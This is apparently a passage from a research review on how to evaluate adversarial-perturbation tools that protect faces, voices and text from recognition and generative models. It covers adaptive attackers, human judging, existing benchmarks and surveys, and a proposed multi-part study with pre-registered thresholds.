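Compression tests how well a protection withstands unintended changes to an image, but an informed opponent may train a model specifically to defeat the protection. *Protego* (2025), which presents a face protection tool, uses the term "adaptive" for an opponent who applies blurring, median filtering, JPEG compression and resizing. *Protego* concedes that fine-tuning a recogniser on protected faces might weaken the protection, but considers this impractical for large search engines because someone would have to label the faces by hand.

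An adequate test of a countermeasure gives the opponent the tool, time to study it and permission to train on its output. An opponent may be able to produce that output itself by running the tool on photographs of people it can already name, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with Fawkes and LowKey. A separate team should play the opponent, because developers have little incentive to break their own tool.

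### Later models

Researchers can confirm that a file still works in three years only by testing it then, but they can get a preliminary answer now from existing models. They can compute the perturbations using surrogates released before a certain date, then test the files on models released afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with photographs of objects. Developers should also store a set of protected files when they release a tool and retest them unchanged as new models appear.

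### Human judges

Human judges need to assess both the protected file and what an unwanted model produces from it. A photograph that no recogniser can match is useless if its owner won't post it. If a cloned voice fools a relative, it is still dangerous despite a low similarity score. The judges should receive unaltered, noisy and protected versions in random order, without labels.

People should help judge the results, answering questions that match the harm the countermeasure is meant to prevent. For audio, listeners can write down what they hear and say whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Software scores alone can mislead because the scoring network may share weaknesses with the surrogate, the model used to create the perturbation. For example, if some of the perturbation survives in an edited photograph, it could lower the face similarity score even though any person would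 recognise the face.

### Existing standards

In their August 2026 survey of visual protections, Zhang and colleagues compare tools on three axes. Transferability is how much access the protector has to the target system, ranging from full access to shared components to surrogate models only. Adaptability is how much processing the protection was tested against, ranging from none to routine compression and resizing to deliberate attempts to remove it. Deployment readiness ranges from laboratory tests to tests on outside systems or with human participants to sustained use.

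Of the 34 tools in the table of protections against image and video generators, only Universal Image Immunization and DORMANT have both the highest transferability and adaptability grades and evidence from outside the laboratory. Only DORMANT, which protects photographs of people from being animated, has evidence from commercial services, six in total. None of the 34 tools has evidence of sustained use.

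The grades describe which tests developers ran, not how well the tools did. Zhang and colleagues state that a tool can be "adaptive" even if removal weakened it. BlurGuard, for example, has the top grades for transferability and adaptability, although face swaps made from its protected portraits were almost identical to those made from unprotected ones. The axes also don't record whether a test included a noise control.

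For face recognition, the survey uses the same axis names but different categories. Adaptability covers features such as whether an authorised person can reverse the change, and deployment readiness records where the protection takes place, such as on the user's device. Fawkes and LowKey therefore have identical entries, despite very different results on Amazon's service. The survey's broader recommendations are more useful: shared benchmarks with informed attackers, and measurements of how much extra data, computing power or other effort an opponent needs to overcome a protection.

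Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark is much stricter about comparing methods under equal conditions. They tested the methods on eight ordinary models and five defences, and found that some failed to beat established baselines. The benchmark continues earlier work such as *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), which compared more than 30 methods and warned that some previous conclusions might not hold up.

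The benchmark's success rate counts every misclassified picture, and its set-up doesn't include random noise. Attacks using one large step, ten small steps and ten steps with momentum fooled one hardened model 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% of the time, although their success rates differed by up to 21 points on VGG-16. The hardened model probably misreads many of these pictures without any perturbation. Nearly all methods succeeded less than 1% of the time when they had to make it give a chosen wrong label. The benchmark is good for comparing search methods, but it can't show how well a protection works for users.

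Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way for companies to estimate how vulnerable their models are before release. Nobody can test every possible surrogate, so they suggest choosing some that resemble the company's model and some that don't, as measured by CKA, with thresholds of about 0.55 for similar networks and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. They recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, and then estimating the overall risk by regression.

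Deliberately including dissimilar models is a good idea, and researchers who study protection can do the same when they choose targets. The procedure's numbers have less support, because the thresholds come from the typical range for convolutional image networks, and Cox and Bunzel report no experiments with the full procedure. Five surrogates are also too few to rule out much. Even under random sampling, if the company's model resists perturbations from all five, up to 45% of comparable surrogates could still defeat it. A protector also can't compute CKA for a model they can't inspect.

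### A study of faces, voices and text

A single study could test all three claims by applying one procedure to three kinds of data. Within a fixed limit on how much it can change each item, the procedure would move the item's embedding as far as possible from the original, averaged over four surrogate models, including a robust one. For text, it would make these changes by choosing replacement words. The table shows a possible design.

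| | Faces | Voices | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| System to disrupt | Face recognisers | Speaker recognisers | Authorship attribution models |
| Other systems for the same file | Image editors and fine-tuned generators | Voice cloners and speech recognisers | Topic and sentiment classifiers |
| Control | Random noise of the same size and texture | Random noise of the same loudness and pitch range | Random replacements under the same rule |
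| Ordinary processing | Compression, then resizing | Compression, then playback and re-recording | Spelling correction and reformatting |
| Question for people | Is this the same person? | Is this the same speaker, and what are the words? | Does the text mean the same? |

Each part would include 200 people with five files each. The margin of error for a difference like the one between 70% and 60% in the noise example would be 4 to 9 points, depending on how much one person's files resemble each other. Each part would also hold out 18 recognition systems from several families, including some released after all the surrogates. At least three should be commercial services, where these exist.

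After the first round, an independent team would receive the tools and have three months to defeat them, much as the VoicePrivacy organisers invited other teams to attack anonymised speech. The team would report how well its attacks worked and how much computing they used. Researchers would then retest the original files on new models after one year and after three years.

Researchers should decide before the study which results would count for and against each claim. The thresholds below are a starting point, and users in greater danger would need stricter ones.

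| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The file works on other recognisers | Recognition is at least 30 points lower than with the control on 17 of 18 systems | Most systems treat the protected file and the control alike, even with strong surrogates |
| The file works on systems with another task | Generators or cloners fail far more often than with the control, and people agree | The output changes no more than it does with the control |
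| The method works on other data | The same procedure clearly beats the control on held-out voice or text systems | The procedure fails even with full access to the target |
| The protection lasts | The 30-point difference survives processing, the independent team and later models | One round of retraining or purification restores nearly normal recognition |

For a user who worries about a list of suspects, "recognition" should mean appearing anywhere among the first 50 matches, as in LowKey's tests.

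The results could differ between the three parts. Text is the most likely to fail because the search can't change it in small steps. If full access to an attribution model didn't help with text, the procedure would probably depend on data that can be changed gradually. A success with voices would then support using the procedure on other signals, such as radio, but not on text.
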